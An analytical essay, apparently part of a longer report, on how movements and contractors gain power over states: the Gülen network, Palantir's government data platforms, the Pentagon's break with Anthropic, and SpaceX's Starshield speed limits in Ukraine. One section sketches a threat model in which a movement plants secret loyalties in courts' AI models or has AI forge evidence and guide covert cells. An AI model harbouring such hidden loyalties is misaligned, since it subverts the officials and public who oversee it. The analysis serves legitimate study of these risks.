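Erdoğan gained most from the failure of the coup. In an April 2017 referendum, voters approved replacing the parliamentary system with a strong presidency, and he won the first election under it in 2018. The Alliance for Shared Values' *The Failed Military Coup in Turkey* (2016), a publication from Aslandoğan's organisation, argues that each crisis brought another institution under his control: the media after the protests of 2013, the judiciary after the corruption investigation, and the army after the coup. The publication is meant to cast Erdoğan as the real usurper, but the sequence also shows how badly the movement's alliance with him turned out for it.

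Erdoğan had two advantages over his former allies. First, he was elected, so he could ask the public to defend his government. The movement denied that its organisation existed, so it could hardly ask the public to defend it. Second, he had legal power over appointments. A follower in the police could arrest a general, but his superiors could transfer or dismiss him the next day. The movement had also helped to break the secular officers' power, which weakened the military, the institution most able to restrain Erdoğan. Its leaders had the same commitment problem as a lab's patron, because they couldn't make him keep sharing power once he no longer needed them. According to Democracy Digest's *Turkey's 30-year coup*, Gülen later said that Erdoğan had never willingly shared power with anyone.

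### A vanguard?

People often compare movements like Gülen's to a vanguard, a small, disciplined core that acts for a larger cause. Lenin set out the best-known version in his 1902 pamphlet *What Is to Be Done?* He argued that workers left to themselves would form trade unions and bargain for better pay, and that educated people had to bring them revolutionary socialism. Because the tsar's police broke up open organisations, he wanted a party led by full-time revolutionaries trained in secrecy, with a national newspaper to connect local groups and teach supporters. Gülen's movement also had a devoted core and, if the prosecutors are right, secret cells. But Lenin hid his organisers while publishing his aim of overthrowing the tsar, and his party attacked the state from outside. Gülen's followers sought promotion within the state and denied any plan to take it over. According to Yavuz, Gülen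 regarded the Turkish state as sacred.

AI could probably take over more of the work of Lenin's revolutionaries than of Gülen's followers. The revolutionaries spent much of their time writing, teaching and organising, while Gülen's followers were valuable mainly because of the posts they held.

### Software cannot hold an office

AI could have done much of the followers' work, but a judge's authority comes from his office and a colonel's from his rank. If an AI ordered a suspect's detention, the prison guards would ignore it. With excellent AI but no followers in office, Gülen's movement could have drafted the indictments against the army officers, but it would have had no prosecutor to file them and no judge to hear the case.

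AI could help get followers into office. A good AI tutor could prepare candidates for exams without stolen answers, for much less money than a network of schools. But the schools and dormitories also gave the movement years to win students' loyalty, and a tutor available to everyone would help rival candidates just as much. AI could also forge more convincing evidence, or advise each cell in place of a human "brother". If it advised every cell, though, investigators could expose them all by seizing one system.

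The government could also use AI to look for followers, but the AI would wrongly flag many innocent people. Suppose a state employs three million people, of whom 50,000 are secret followers, and a model detects 90% of the followers but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 45,000 followers and 147,500 innocent people. A court that cared about evidence could not convict on that basis, but a ruler willing to dismiss the innocent could remove most of the movement in a few weeks.

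AI could also make followers who already hold office more powerful. The plotters in 2016 had to rely on soldiers who might change sides. A few plotters could have been much more dangerous with robots that obeyed whichever colonel commanded their unit. But if the robots had put the president's orders first, they would have defended Erdoğan.

### When the state automates the office

AI could replace the followers themselves only where the state had automated the posts they held. This could happen gradually. At first a model might draft rulings that a judge reads and corrects. As her caseload grew, she might approve nearly every draft unread, and the model would then decide most cases even though she still signed them. Finally, the law might let the model's decisions take effect without any official's approval, as German law already allows for tax assessments. In an army, the equivalent would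 be weapons that needed no officer to pass on orders.

A movement would then gain more by influencing the company that supplied the courts' software than by placing followers in the courts. It could recruit engineers who trained the model or wrote its instructions, or find an ally on the company's board. OpenAI's board, for example, has included people sympathetic to effective altruism. Followers in a ministry could help by choosing the supplier. The movement might need a few dozen people instead of tens of thousands, and one software update could perhaps give it the influence that Gülen's followers took decades to build.

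A movement that relied on secretly loyal AI models instead of human followers could also lose everything at once more easily. An investigator who exposed one cell of Gülen's followers learned little about the others, but one who found a secret loyalty in a court's model would have found it in every court that used the same model. The government could then restore an older version or change supplier, which might take weeks or months. By contrast, Turkish police were still carrying out raids in all 81 provinces ten years after the coup attempt. That delay in replacing the model would be too long only if the movement had already used the software to seize power.

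The movement would still face the problem it had with Erdoğan, because the government would award the contract and could cancel it. Automation might also strengthen the ruler's position. The British committee warned that the purges could weaken Turkey's army, and that risk gave Erdoğan a reason to limit them. A ruler who could replace dismissed officials with AI would have less reason to limit a purge. The movement's best hope would be a supplier that the government could not easily replace, perhaps a contractor whose software already connected the ministries' records.

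## Palantir between the state and the models

Palantir, an American company, may already be a contractor of this kind for some governments. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and three others founded it in the early 2000s with initial funding from the CIA's investment arm, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump praises Palantir’s ‘war-fighting capabilities’ after Anthropic comparison*. Karp is now its chief executive. Armies, immigration officers and hospitals use Palantir's software to connect their records. The company says it makes no AI models, but some of these customers run other companies' models on top of its software.

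### What the software does

Governments keep their records in many separate systems. British police officers, for example, have to use dozens, each with its own login. An article from The Economist, carried by Hindustan Times (2026), describes how Palantir's engineers combine this data into a single version that non-technical staff can use. The software organizes records by the people, places, objects and events they describe, and stores the links between these. A row in a hospital database and a line in a housing file can then appear as facts about the same woman. The client decides which staff may see which facts, and the software can log what they look at.

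When an official asks an AI model a question through the platform, the platform finds the relevant records that the official is allowed to see, sends them to the model and displays its answer. The records stay in the platform, so a client can in principle change models without moving its data.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a Palantir tool called ELITE to find people it may want to deport. Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* relays reporting by the news site 404 Media on what the tool shows its users. Any tool of this kind would also need, in some form, less visible steps such as matching records.

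Before officers can use ELITE, ICE has to obtain records from other agencies. These reportedly include addresses from the health department, which oversees Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2025 ICE signed an agreement that would let it receive personal data on nearly 80 million Medicaid patients. The software then has to match records that describe the same person. It may link an immigration file to a Medicaid record with the same birth date but a slightly different name. If the records belong to different people, this would attach one person's address to the other's file.

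The officer logs in, and the software checks what he has permission to see. It shows him a map of possible targets. When he selects one, he gets a dossier on that person and a "confidence score" for the current address. He or his superiors then decide whether to send a team.

Even if the scores are accurate, officers who visit every address with a score of 80% will go to the wrong home one time in five. The score also depends on technical judgements, such as whether a recent clinic visit counts for more than an old immigration form. Palantir's engineers may therefore affect which homes officers visit, but ICE decides whether to send officers at all.

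### What governments have bought

| Client | What it bought | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army | Software agreement | Up to $10 billion | 2025 |
| US Department of War | Maven Smart System | Up to $1.3 billion | 2024, limit raised in May 2025 |
| ICE | Three orders, including ELITE | About $303 million committed | 2022 to 2026 |
| Poland | Maven Smart System | About $300 million | November 2026, for five years |
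| NHS England | Federated Data Platform | £330 million | 2023 to March 2029 |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Software agreement | £240.6 million | December 2025 to March 2029 |

These figures mix spending limits, commitments and estimates, so their total would not show what Palantir has earned. The Army agreement is the largest and the least certain. Barchart's *Palantir Might Soon Take Over the Intelligence Agencies* calls it tentative, and the Army spends the money through smaller orders. In September 2026, the Army awarded Palantir $48.1 million to modernise its ammunition management (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*).

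Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to label drone images. It now combines battlefield data on a digital map, helps commanders identify targets and pairs them with weapons. Every US regional command uses it. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable, long-term funding.

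ICE has been a Palantir customer since 2011. In 2026 it placed two orders, worth $86.3 million and $45.8 million, to modernise its case-management systems. Its parent department also has a $1 billion purchasing agreement with the company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Reject Palantir Donations, Citing Surveillance* (2026).

In England, the Federated Data Platform links hospital records so that staff can schedule operations, plan discharges and notice when a cancer patient has missed a step in treatment. TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?* reports official projections that the programme will cost £1.1 billion over its lifetime and bring £808 million in benefits.

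### Knowledge of the data and the cost of leaving

Palantir's staff learn how a client's records fit together and may see some of them. The company says its customers own and control their data and that it never keeps the data for its own purposes. The NHS recently apologised for not disclosing that some Palantir staff would be able to see identifiable patient data. The Economist considers the danger small because hospitals still control the records and Palantir's engineers are not legally allowed to browse them for other purposes.

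Poland negotiated stricter terms. Palantir will have no remote access to the system and no encryption keys, according to Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that these terms settle where the data is but not who writes and updates the software. A malicious update could change what every commander sees on his map. Nobody has shown that Palantir has done this, and getting caught would probably destroy its business. But Poland would need good engineers of its own to rule it out.

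Palantir also has a more ordinary advantage, which is that its customers find it hard to leave. TechRadar's *Government considers break clause in Palantir's £330 million NHS data contract* quotes the MP Martin Wrigley, who says the NHS will keep no software and no intellectual property when its subscription ends. The NHS would have to rebuild its tools elsewhere and retrain its staff. According to europeanpowell's *One end date is not an exit*, Britain's electricity grid operator reportedly said its critical processes now rely too heavily on Palantir for it to hold a competitive tender.

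The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Once the military has shut those down, it has fewer systems to return to if it stops using Maven. Stead and Hobbs list this kind of technological dependency among the ways that power can become entrenched.

Critics say that Palantir creates the dependency by charging little at first. Dark (2026), in *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals*, reports, for example, that Palantir charged the NHS £1 for its first pandemic contract. In 2022 it ran a system for housing Ukrainian refugees for free, and within two years the price had passed £10 million. Dark works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against Palantir, but the government's chief commercial officer also criticised the practice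 in 2023.

How much a supplier can charge a locked-in client depends on what it would cost the client to leave. Suppose a rival would provide the same service for £40 million a year, but switching would cost £60 million once. Over a five-year contract, Palantir could charge up to £52 million a year before leaving became cheaper. Palantir would gain up to £12 million a year over the rival's price, but no power to decide which patients a hospital treats.

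To turn lock-in into political power, Palantir would have to threaten to withdraw its service unless a government changed its policy. It could presumably make such a threat only once, because the government would immediately start looking for a replacement and might seize the software. Karp seems aware of this risk. In March 2026 he warned that technology companies that "screw the military" could lead to the nationalisation of "our technology", according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*.

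### Influence over procurement and political ties

Palantir has often fought to get contracts that officials did not want to give it. In 2016 it sued the US Army for a second chance at a contract and won. In 2026 it challenged the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had been building its own data system, MARS, since 2018. Palantir argued that the agency was wasting public money and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product. Mint's *AI firm Palantir locked in battle with Pentagon DIA* reports that an unnamed Trump administration official said he would not be surprised by swift action to give any company that wanted to compete a fair chance.

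In August 2026 the Pentagon gave Palantir up to $244 million of work without competitive bidding, and a memo ordered agencies to find uses for its software (Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*). This is the best evidence that Palantir influences what the state buys, although the officials who wrote the memo may simply have liked the product. But that same month, the DIA's chief AI officer announced a 90-day effort to build the agency's own AI platform and said the agency had adopted an open technical standard (Edwards (2026), in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*). Open standards let tools from different suppliers work together, which makes each supplier easier to replace.

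Palantir also has powerful political allies. Thiel employed, mentored and financed J.D. Vance, who is now vice-president (Cybernews, *Palantir stocks have plunged, but Poland dives in and signs deal*). President Trump has praised the company by name, and it gave $10 million towards his White House ballroom. Mother Jones, a magazine critical of Trump, found no evidence that any company had won a contract in explicit exchange for such gifts, and Palantir denies discussing any such exchange.

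Political ties help less when the other party wins. Some Democrats now return donations from Palantir's staff, and their party takes control of Congress in January 2027. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered all federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch. Agencies must consider ending the contracts of contractors that don't comply. The order may protect Palantir from some awkward questions, but it gives the president another way to punish the company if it displeases him.

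### Clients that refused or left

In May 2026 the London mayor's policing office blocked a £50 million contract between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police, saying that the police had seriously considered only one supplier and had broken procurement rules. Palantir claimed that the office had wrongly taken the company's "values and ethics" into account, and asked the High Court to order that it receive the contract (Jewish News' *Sadiq Khan’s emails to be searched in Palantir legal battle* (2026)). Palantir dropped the case in October. The mayor backed down from his remarks about the company, but by then the police had begun a new procurement (Prinsley's *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* (2026)).

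Other clients have replaced Palantir or plan to. Britain's housing ministry built its own system for matching refugees with homes and says it saves millions of pounds. France announced in June that its domestic intelligence service would move to ChapsVision, a French company, though not before 2028.

The Economist reported that French and German security chiefs would replace a "digital backbone" that relies on Palantir. Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting, describes a weaker commitment by the two countries to look into developing their own defence software. It adds that the Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028.

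In June a committee of British MPs recommended ending Palantir's NHS contract early. A break clause would have let the government decide in February 2027 to end it that spring. Ministers concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. On 16 November they announced that they would keep the contract until March 2029 and start looking for a replacement in late 2027 (The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*). They did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

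This looks like a victory for Palantir, but it doesn't show that hospitals need the software. Of the 139 hospital trusts that NHS England counted as using the platform in June 2026, 52 used none of its apps. A study by the Health Foundation, a think tank, found that trusts with Palantir's discharge tool cut delays no faster than trusts without it. The harder problem was finding a replacement in the few months before the break clause took effect. Foxglove replies that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends.

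European governments that want to stop using Palantir are therefore giving themselves about two years to do so. That is too slow to help in a sudden crisis, but Palantir is not dominant as long as its clients can leave. Poland's defence ministry is also developing two systems, AIRON and NEFRYT, that could eventually replace Maven.

### When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

A broker also depends on the companies that supply its models. Palantir's Maven had used Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, and parts of Maven relied on instructions and workflows that developers had built with Claude.

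Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). The Pentagon wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026)). One official complained that the limits left a large grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate every use with a supplier.

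In late February 2026 Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Executive Gov reports that agencies already using Claude had six months to phase it out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

Palantir was not a party to the dispute, but it had to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. The Pentagon's AI chief said in mid-March that even starting the move would take more than a month, and that he wanted several models instead of one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Such changes are slow, according to Scientific American, because engineers have to remove each connection separately, a new model must pass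 security reviews before it can run on a classified system, and users have to learn how the new model tends to fail.

By October the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic's AI, according to Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. He said in a television interview that the change had not affected operations, and that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). People who build applications on the platform choose among these models.

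Sankar's account is plausible, because the Pentagon had wanted several models since March and had a deadline. But he was also advertising, since he said the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. He gave no date for the change and no test results comparing the new models with Claude. The safest conclusion is that Palantir had replaced Claude within about eight months. How much the switch cost and how it affected quality are unknown.

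*Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge permanently blocked Anthropic's supply-chain designation as illegal. But a court can more easily stop a government from punishing a supplier than make it a willing customer, and Sankar's remarks suggest that the Pentagon had still not gone back to Claude by October.

Palantir came out of the dispute stronger than its supplier. On 9 March, within two weeks of the ban, Feinberg signed the order giving Maven long-term funding while the software still needed rebuilding. The military could do without one model because several others were good enough, but it apparently had no substitute for the system that connected the models to its data.

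The dispute also shows how a broker can weaken a lab's control over the use of its models. Anthropic tried to stop its largest government customer from using Claude in ways that might help a future ruler abuse power. Such restrictions are much less effective when the broker's platform lets the customer switch to a less restrictive supplier.

### Can access controls restrain a government?

Karp argues that his software protects people from the state. In a letter to shareholders in February 2026, he wrote that detailed permissions make sure "the state and its agents can see only what ought to be seen", and that audit logs catch people who break the rules. He told CNBC that critics of ICE should be protesting for more Palantir.

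He is right about one kind of abuse. A police officer who looks up his former wife in a paper archive may leave no trace, whereas a well-designed system can block or record the search. Access controls are most useful against junior officials who act without their superiors' approval.

Access controls and logs offer much less protection when an agency's leaders are the ones misusing the software, because the client writes the rules. If two departments agree that ICE may see Medicaid records, the software will give ICE officers the access the agreement allows. Logs restrain leaders only if a court, legislature or inspector can read them and punish what they reveal. If only the leaders can read the logs, they may use them to identify an official who has been collecting evidence against them. Erdoğan's government, for example, would have found such records useful in its search for Gülen's followers.

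Some former employees also reject Karp's view of the company. In May 2025, thirteen of them published a letter accusing Palantir and other technology companies of helping to normalise authoritarianism.

The product also does not automatically come with good controls. In September 2025 a US Army memo found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls" in a battlefield system that the weapons company Anduril was developing with Palantir and Microsoft as subcontractors. The memo warned that insiders could misuse the system. Palantir disputed the reports, and the Army said it had dealt with the problems.

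Outside auditors may not fill the gap. Several AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to external audits, but Palantir did not. Sankar said the accord was for companies that make models, and that deploying models safely was already Palantir's "entire business" (CBS News' *Transcript* (2026)). An auditor who examines only a lab could find its model safe and learn nothing about the records that a broker connects to it.

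### Palantir's power and its clients' power

Palantir has some power of its own, but mostly over contracts, and none of the disputes described here was about who governs. It forced the US Army to reconsider the company in 2016, and it kept its NHS contract against the advice of MPs. But it could not get London's police office to approve a deal, and it had to remove Claude when the president told it to.

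Palantir's software adds much more to the power of its clients than to the company's own. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that cuts the work from 4,000 hours to four. He was describing an advantage in war, but a president who turned similar tools on his own population would also need fewer cooperative officials. Palantir would be supplying that president rather than competing with him for power.

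Foreign clients face a different risk, which is that Washington could order an American company to stop serving them, much as it once barred non-Americans from Anthropic's latest models. Poland controls its own servers, so Maven would probably keep running there for a while, but the Polish army would get no more updates. A satellite company, by contrast, can cut off a customer remotely. The Economist points out that Britain depends far more heavily on Microsoft than on Palantir. With either company, most of the power would belong to the US government, even though the company carried out the order.

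A broker could gain more power of its own if states kept automating. Suppose AI agents on its platform did most of a ministry's work, and the officials who knew how to do that work had retired. The ministry could not function for a week without the broker. The broker might also be the only organisation that understood the system well enough to notice a hidden change.

More capable AI might instead make brokers easier to replace. Much of the cost of leaving Palantir comes from writing and testing new software, which AI is making cheaper. The investor Michael Burry argues that Anthropic is already beating Palantir in competing for companies' AI spending. If a lab took over the broker's business, it could both train the models and run the system through which officials use them. That would give an insider a stronger position than Palantir's.

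## Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on SpaceX's satellites since the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. SpaceX can cut off a customer much faster than Palantir could. In October 2026 the army's drones began to lose contact whenever they flew faster than a certain speed. Nobody has admitted ordering this speed limit on the military satellite service the drones use.

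### How the army came to depend on SpaceX

Starlink is SpaceX's commercial internet service, which connects small flat dishes, called terminals, to thousands of satellites in low orbit. In 2022 a cyberattack crippled the satellite network that Ukraine had been using, and SpaceX switched on Starlink within days of a Ukrainian minister's request. By March 2025 Ukraine had received about 47,000 terminals, including 19,500 from Poland, according to Portal Obronny's *Jeśli Elon Musk odłączy Ukrainę od Starlinka, to cały front upadnie?* Soldiers use the terminals to talk, aim artillery and steer drones far beyond the range of ordinary radio.

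Starshield is the version of Starlink for governments and armies, and runs on the same satellites. Ukraine's army began moving its communications and drone control to Starshield in December 2024. Digi24's *Kievul insistă pentru reînnoirea contractului pentru Starshield* (2026) reports that Washington agreed because the Pentagon would gain more control over how Ukraine used the system. In principle, the move put a government in charge. Members of Congress had worried for years about Musk's control of Starlink, and a congressional aide told the Associated Press that this was part of the reason for creating Starshield.

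### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near the coast of Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet with explosive sea drones. The Ukrainians had thought Starlink already worked there. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and that he would have obeyed an order from the US president, but none came. Isaacson's biography, published in September 2023, originally said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink near the coast, so that the drones lost contact and washed ashore. Isaacson corrected this after Musk objected.

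After the correction, Isaacson's account described a refusal to extend service rather than an act of sabotage. But a later Reuters investigation, carried by Mint as *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, reported an incident closer to his first version. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. The three people thought Musk feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a nuclear attack, a fear some senior US officials shared. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors.

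In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for attacks, according to B1TV's *Firma SpaceX a lui Elon Musk interzice Kievului să folosească tehnologia Starlink*. The US aid agency USAID had helped supply 5,175 of the early terminals. A draft agreement reserved them for civilian users such as hospitals and schools, although everyone knew the army was fighting with Starlink, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2025). An army that routinely breaks its supplier's terms makes it easier for the supplier to justify restricting service later.

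### How an operator restricts a terminal

SpaceX has not explained how it applies its limits, but the basic method can be inferred from how such a network operates. The satellites aim narrow beams at small areas of ground called cells. To serve a terminal, the network needs its account and location, so the terminal finds its position by satellite navigation and reports it.

The operator can stop serving a cell, which disconnects everyone in it. At Kherson, staff reportedly watched the hexagonal cells go dark on an internal map. The operator can also refuse particular accounts in a given area, or accept only terminals on an approved list. In early 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry used such a list to block Russian units from using smuggled terminals.

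Enforcing a speed limit takes only one more calculation. The network compares a terminal's successive positions and drops the connection if the terminal is moving faster than 161 km/h (100 mph), or about 45 metres per second. A terminal in a trench or a lorry therefore keeps working, while one on a fast drone is cut off. The operator can also vary the limit by location, so that the same drone stays connected on one side of a line and loses contact on the other.

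This matters most for interceptors, the drones Ukraine uses to chase Russian attack drones. Russia's jet-powered Shaheds fly at 300 to 400 km/h, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy accuses SpaceX of restricting Starshield terminal speeds*. An interceptor limited to 161 km/h falls 2.3 to 4 kilometres further behind every minute.

### The October limits

SpaceX's speed limits on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones began on 14 October. Terminals cut out at about 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the equipment. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that the army had received no warning and that several missions had failed (The Insider, *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*, 2026).

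Musk replied the same day that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits were up to the military and "ultimately POTUS" (President Trump). Antena 3's *Elon Musk dă vina pe Administrația Trump pentru restricționarea Starlink în Ucraina* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Musk added that SpaceX controlled the commercial Starlink service and that nobody could use it for offensive military action.

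Trump had a motive to limit Ukraine's use of Starshield, because he blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries for high fuel prices just before the midterms. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk, who was also angry about the refinery attacks, had given the order himself. Its sources disagreed about whether he had consulted Trump first. In the Journal's account, carried by Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, SpaceX representatives then called the White House to try to agree on a message that the two had coordinated. Both reports could be right if someone in the White House asked for the limits and Musk told his engineers to impose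 them.

The administration's denials were inconsistent. Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Ukraine did not have Starshield, according to Yeni Şafak's *Rubio says Ukraine Starshield request under discussion*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that Washington had reduced Ukraine's access to Starlink and pointed to the terms of service. Vice-President J.D. Vance hinted that the White House and Musk had coordinated.

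Trump then phoned Musk and urged him to ease the limits, according to officials cited by the Journal and quoted in Raw Story's *Trump privately raged at Elon Musk amid mounting Starlink backlash* (2026). On 24 October, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced stable connections at speeds above 400 km/h in *Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed* (2026). That weekend, Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had limited commercial Starlink and accused Ukraine of breaking the service's terms, which Ukraine denied. He still said the government was responsible for Starshield.

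The phone call is the best evidence that Musk could lift the limits, regardless of who first wanted them. If the government alone had controlled the system, Trump could have ordered the Pentagon to lift them.

### An inspector general who would not investigate

Nine senators, four Republicans and five Democrats, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out whether any US official had ordered, approved or known in advance about the changes. The inspector general, Platte Moring, refused in a letter of 27 October. The Pulse of NH's *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Moring's office first suggested that the senators ask the department's policy chief. The policy office called the disruptions a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, which oversee the military's contract with SpaceX, and Moring then gave the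 senators the same answer.

Moring's spokeswoman said he might reconsider if new information emerged, but such information would normally come from an investigation. An earlier inspector general, Robert Storch, opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether Musk and SpaceX had properly reported Musk's contacts with foreign leaders. Trump dismissed Storch and more than a dozen other inspectors general early in 2025. The New Republic's *Did Trump Quietly Kill a Sensitive Pentagon Probe into Elon Musk?* could not establish whether the inquiry was a reason for Storch's dismissal.

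### The limits return

On 12 November Zelenskyy said that terminals moving faster than 161 km/h were again losing their connection, this time over Russian-occupied territory and along the front line. He called the limits systematic and said they were helping Russia kill more Ukrainians. SpaceX told Axios, "This is false. There has been no change." Three days later its representatives blamed technical problems, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*. Trump's envoys were in Moscow for talks with Vladimir Putin on the day Zelenskyy spoke. Banner and Backbone relays a report that senior Ukrainian officials thought the limits were meant to pressure Kyiv in the peace negotiations.

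In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US*, a defence ministry source said that Ukrainian specialists recorded the limit throughout the occupied territory but nowhere on Ukrainian-held land. A technical fault that started at exactly 100 mph and stopped at the front would be very strange, so a deliberate setting is much more likely. SpaceX's denial could still be true in a narrow sense if government staff changed the setting, or if the limits over occupied land were never lifted in October. The second is possible because the ministry did not say where it had taken its measurements.

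By late November, full speed had returned over Ukrainian-held territory but not beyond it. Interceptors had to wait for Shaheds to cross the front, which Zelenskyy said was often too late. Military sources in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* said Ukraine was also losing many of the drones it sent against depots and launch sites in occupied areas, and had cancelled some missions.

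On 1 December a NATO official said that the alliance could not work out who was making the decisions, Voice of America's Ukrainian service reported. The next day, Rubio said that Starlink was working as intended and that the contracts for Starshield in Ukraine were not yet in force, while Ukraine's foreign minister said that limits remained. Rubio's statement is also hard to reconcile with that of Denys Sienik, Ukraine's senior diplomat in Washington. According to UNN's *Ukraine's contract for access to Starshield is nearing its end* (2026), Sienik says that Ukraine already has a Starshield contract with the US government and that it expires in mid-2027.

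### Power to withhold and power to command

The owner of a network can refuse service, as Musk did near Crimea, delay it, or bargain over it. In a war, a delay of a few days can decide a battle. In autumn 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for Ukraine's service. Musk publicly dropped the complaint after an outcry, but by June 2023 the Pentagon had agreed to pay. On 24 October 2026 he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse immediately without Starlink. He added that this was "not a threat", but Ukraine's ministers still had to take into account the possibility of losing the service.

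Musk can cut off Starlink service, but he cannot order a Ukrainian brigade to advance, appoint a minister or collect a tax. When terminals fail, Ukrainian commanders still decide how to use the rest of their forces and equipment. After the shutdown at Kherson, Ukrainian forces recaptured both Beryslav and Kherson city.

A threat to withhold a service can work like a command if the victim would rather obey than go without it. But the victim has to believe that the service will continue if it obeys, and Ukraine has had trouble even finding out who would be giving the orders.

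A network owner would be more dangerous as the ally of someone who already commanded troops. During a coup, he could disconnect the units that stayed loyal to the government and leave the plotters' units online. One day of this might be enough for the coup to succeed. Afterwards, he would face the same commitment problem as a lab's patron, because the commander would have the army and could break any promise made to him.

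### What a state can do in return

Ukraine has little financial leverage, and Poland pays for its Starlink subscriptions. At $80 a month, the top consumer price that Portal Obronny quotes, 47,000 terminals would bring SpaceX about $45 million a year, less than a tenth of what Musk gave to super PACs for the 2026 midterms. A stronger Starshield contract could require advance notice of any limit, a written order from a named official and a log that both governments could read. Those terms would make it much harder for everyone to deny responsibility for a cutoff, though they would not prevent one. Sienik wants negotiations to start now, but Ukraine cannot yet replace the service it will be bargaining for.

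The United States could compel SpaceX to provide a service. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders first, and communications law gives him further powers in wartime. Ukraine cannot do this, because the satellites and engineers are outside its jurisdiction. The American powers would not help Ukraine if the White House had wanted the limits.

SpaceX needs licences too, from American regulators for its launches and radio frequencies, and from the countries where it sells Starlink. Ukraine could revoke SpaceX's licence, but that would cut off its own army. The US government has more leverage but also depends on the company. When Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts during their quarrel in June 2025, Musk said he would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts. He withdrew the threat within hours, and SpaceX kept its main contracts.

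Rival networks are the most lasting remedy, but they take the longest to build. In March 2025, the satellite services that Sweden and Germany supplied could not have replaced Starlink. After the October limits, the Finnish satellite company Iceye announced that it would work with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry on satellite communications for Ukraine, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *У США відмовилися з’ясовувати, хто наказав уповільнити Starlink в Україні*. Ukraine can also replace Starlink one task at a time. It reportedly used an Israeli system, HiSKY, to attack the Crimean Bridge, and UNIAN's *"Я перевіряв": Рубіо пояснив, що відбувається зі Starlink та Starshield в Україні* reports that HiSKY also works over Russia.

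### Why the network matters more than the model

Since SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk has been an insider at an AI developer as well as a contractor. But he refused the Crimea request, and reportedly cut off service in Kherson, before xAI existed. The speed limits did not require AI either, since software only had to compare a drone's speed with the limit.

Starlink gives Musk more power over Ukraine than an AI model would because it is much harder to replace. Cursor had other suppliers when OpenAI threatened to withdraw its models, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within about eight months. An army can also download an open-weight model and keep it, but no other company has a satellite network comparable to Starlink.

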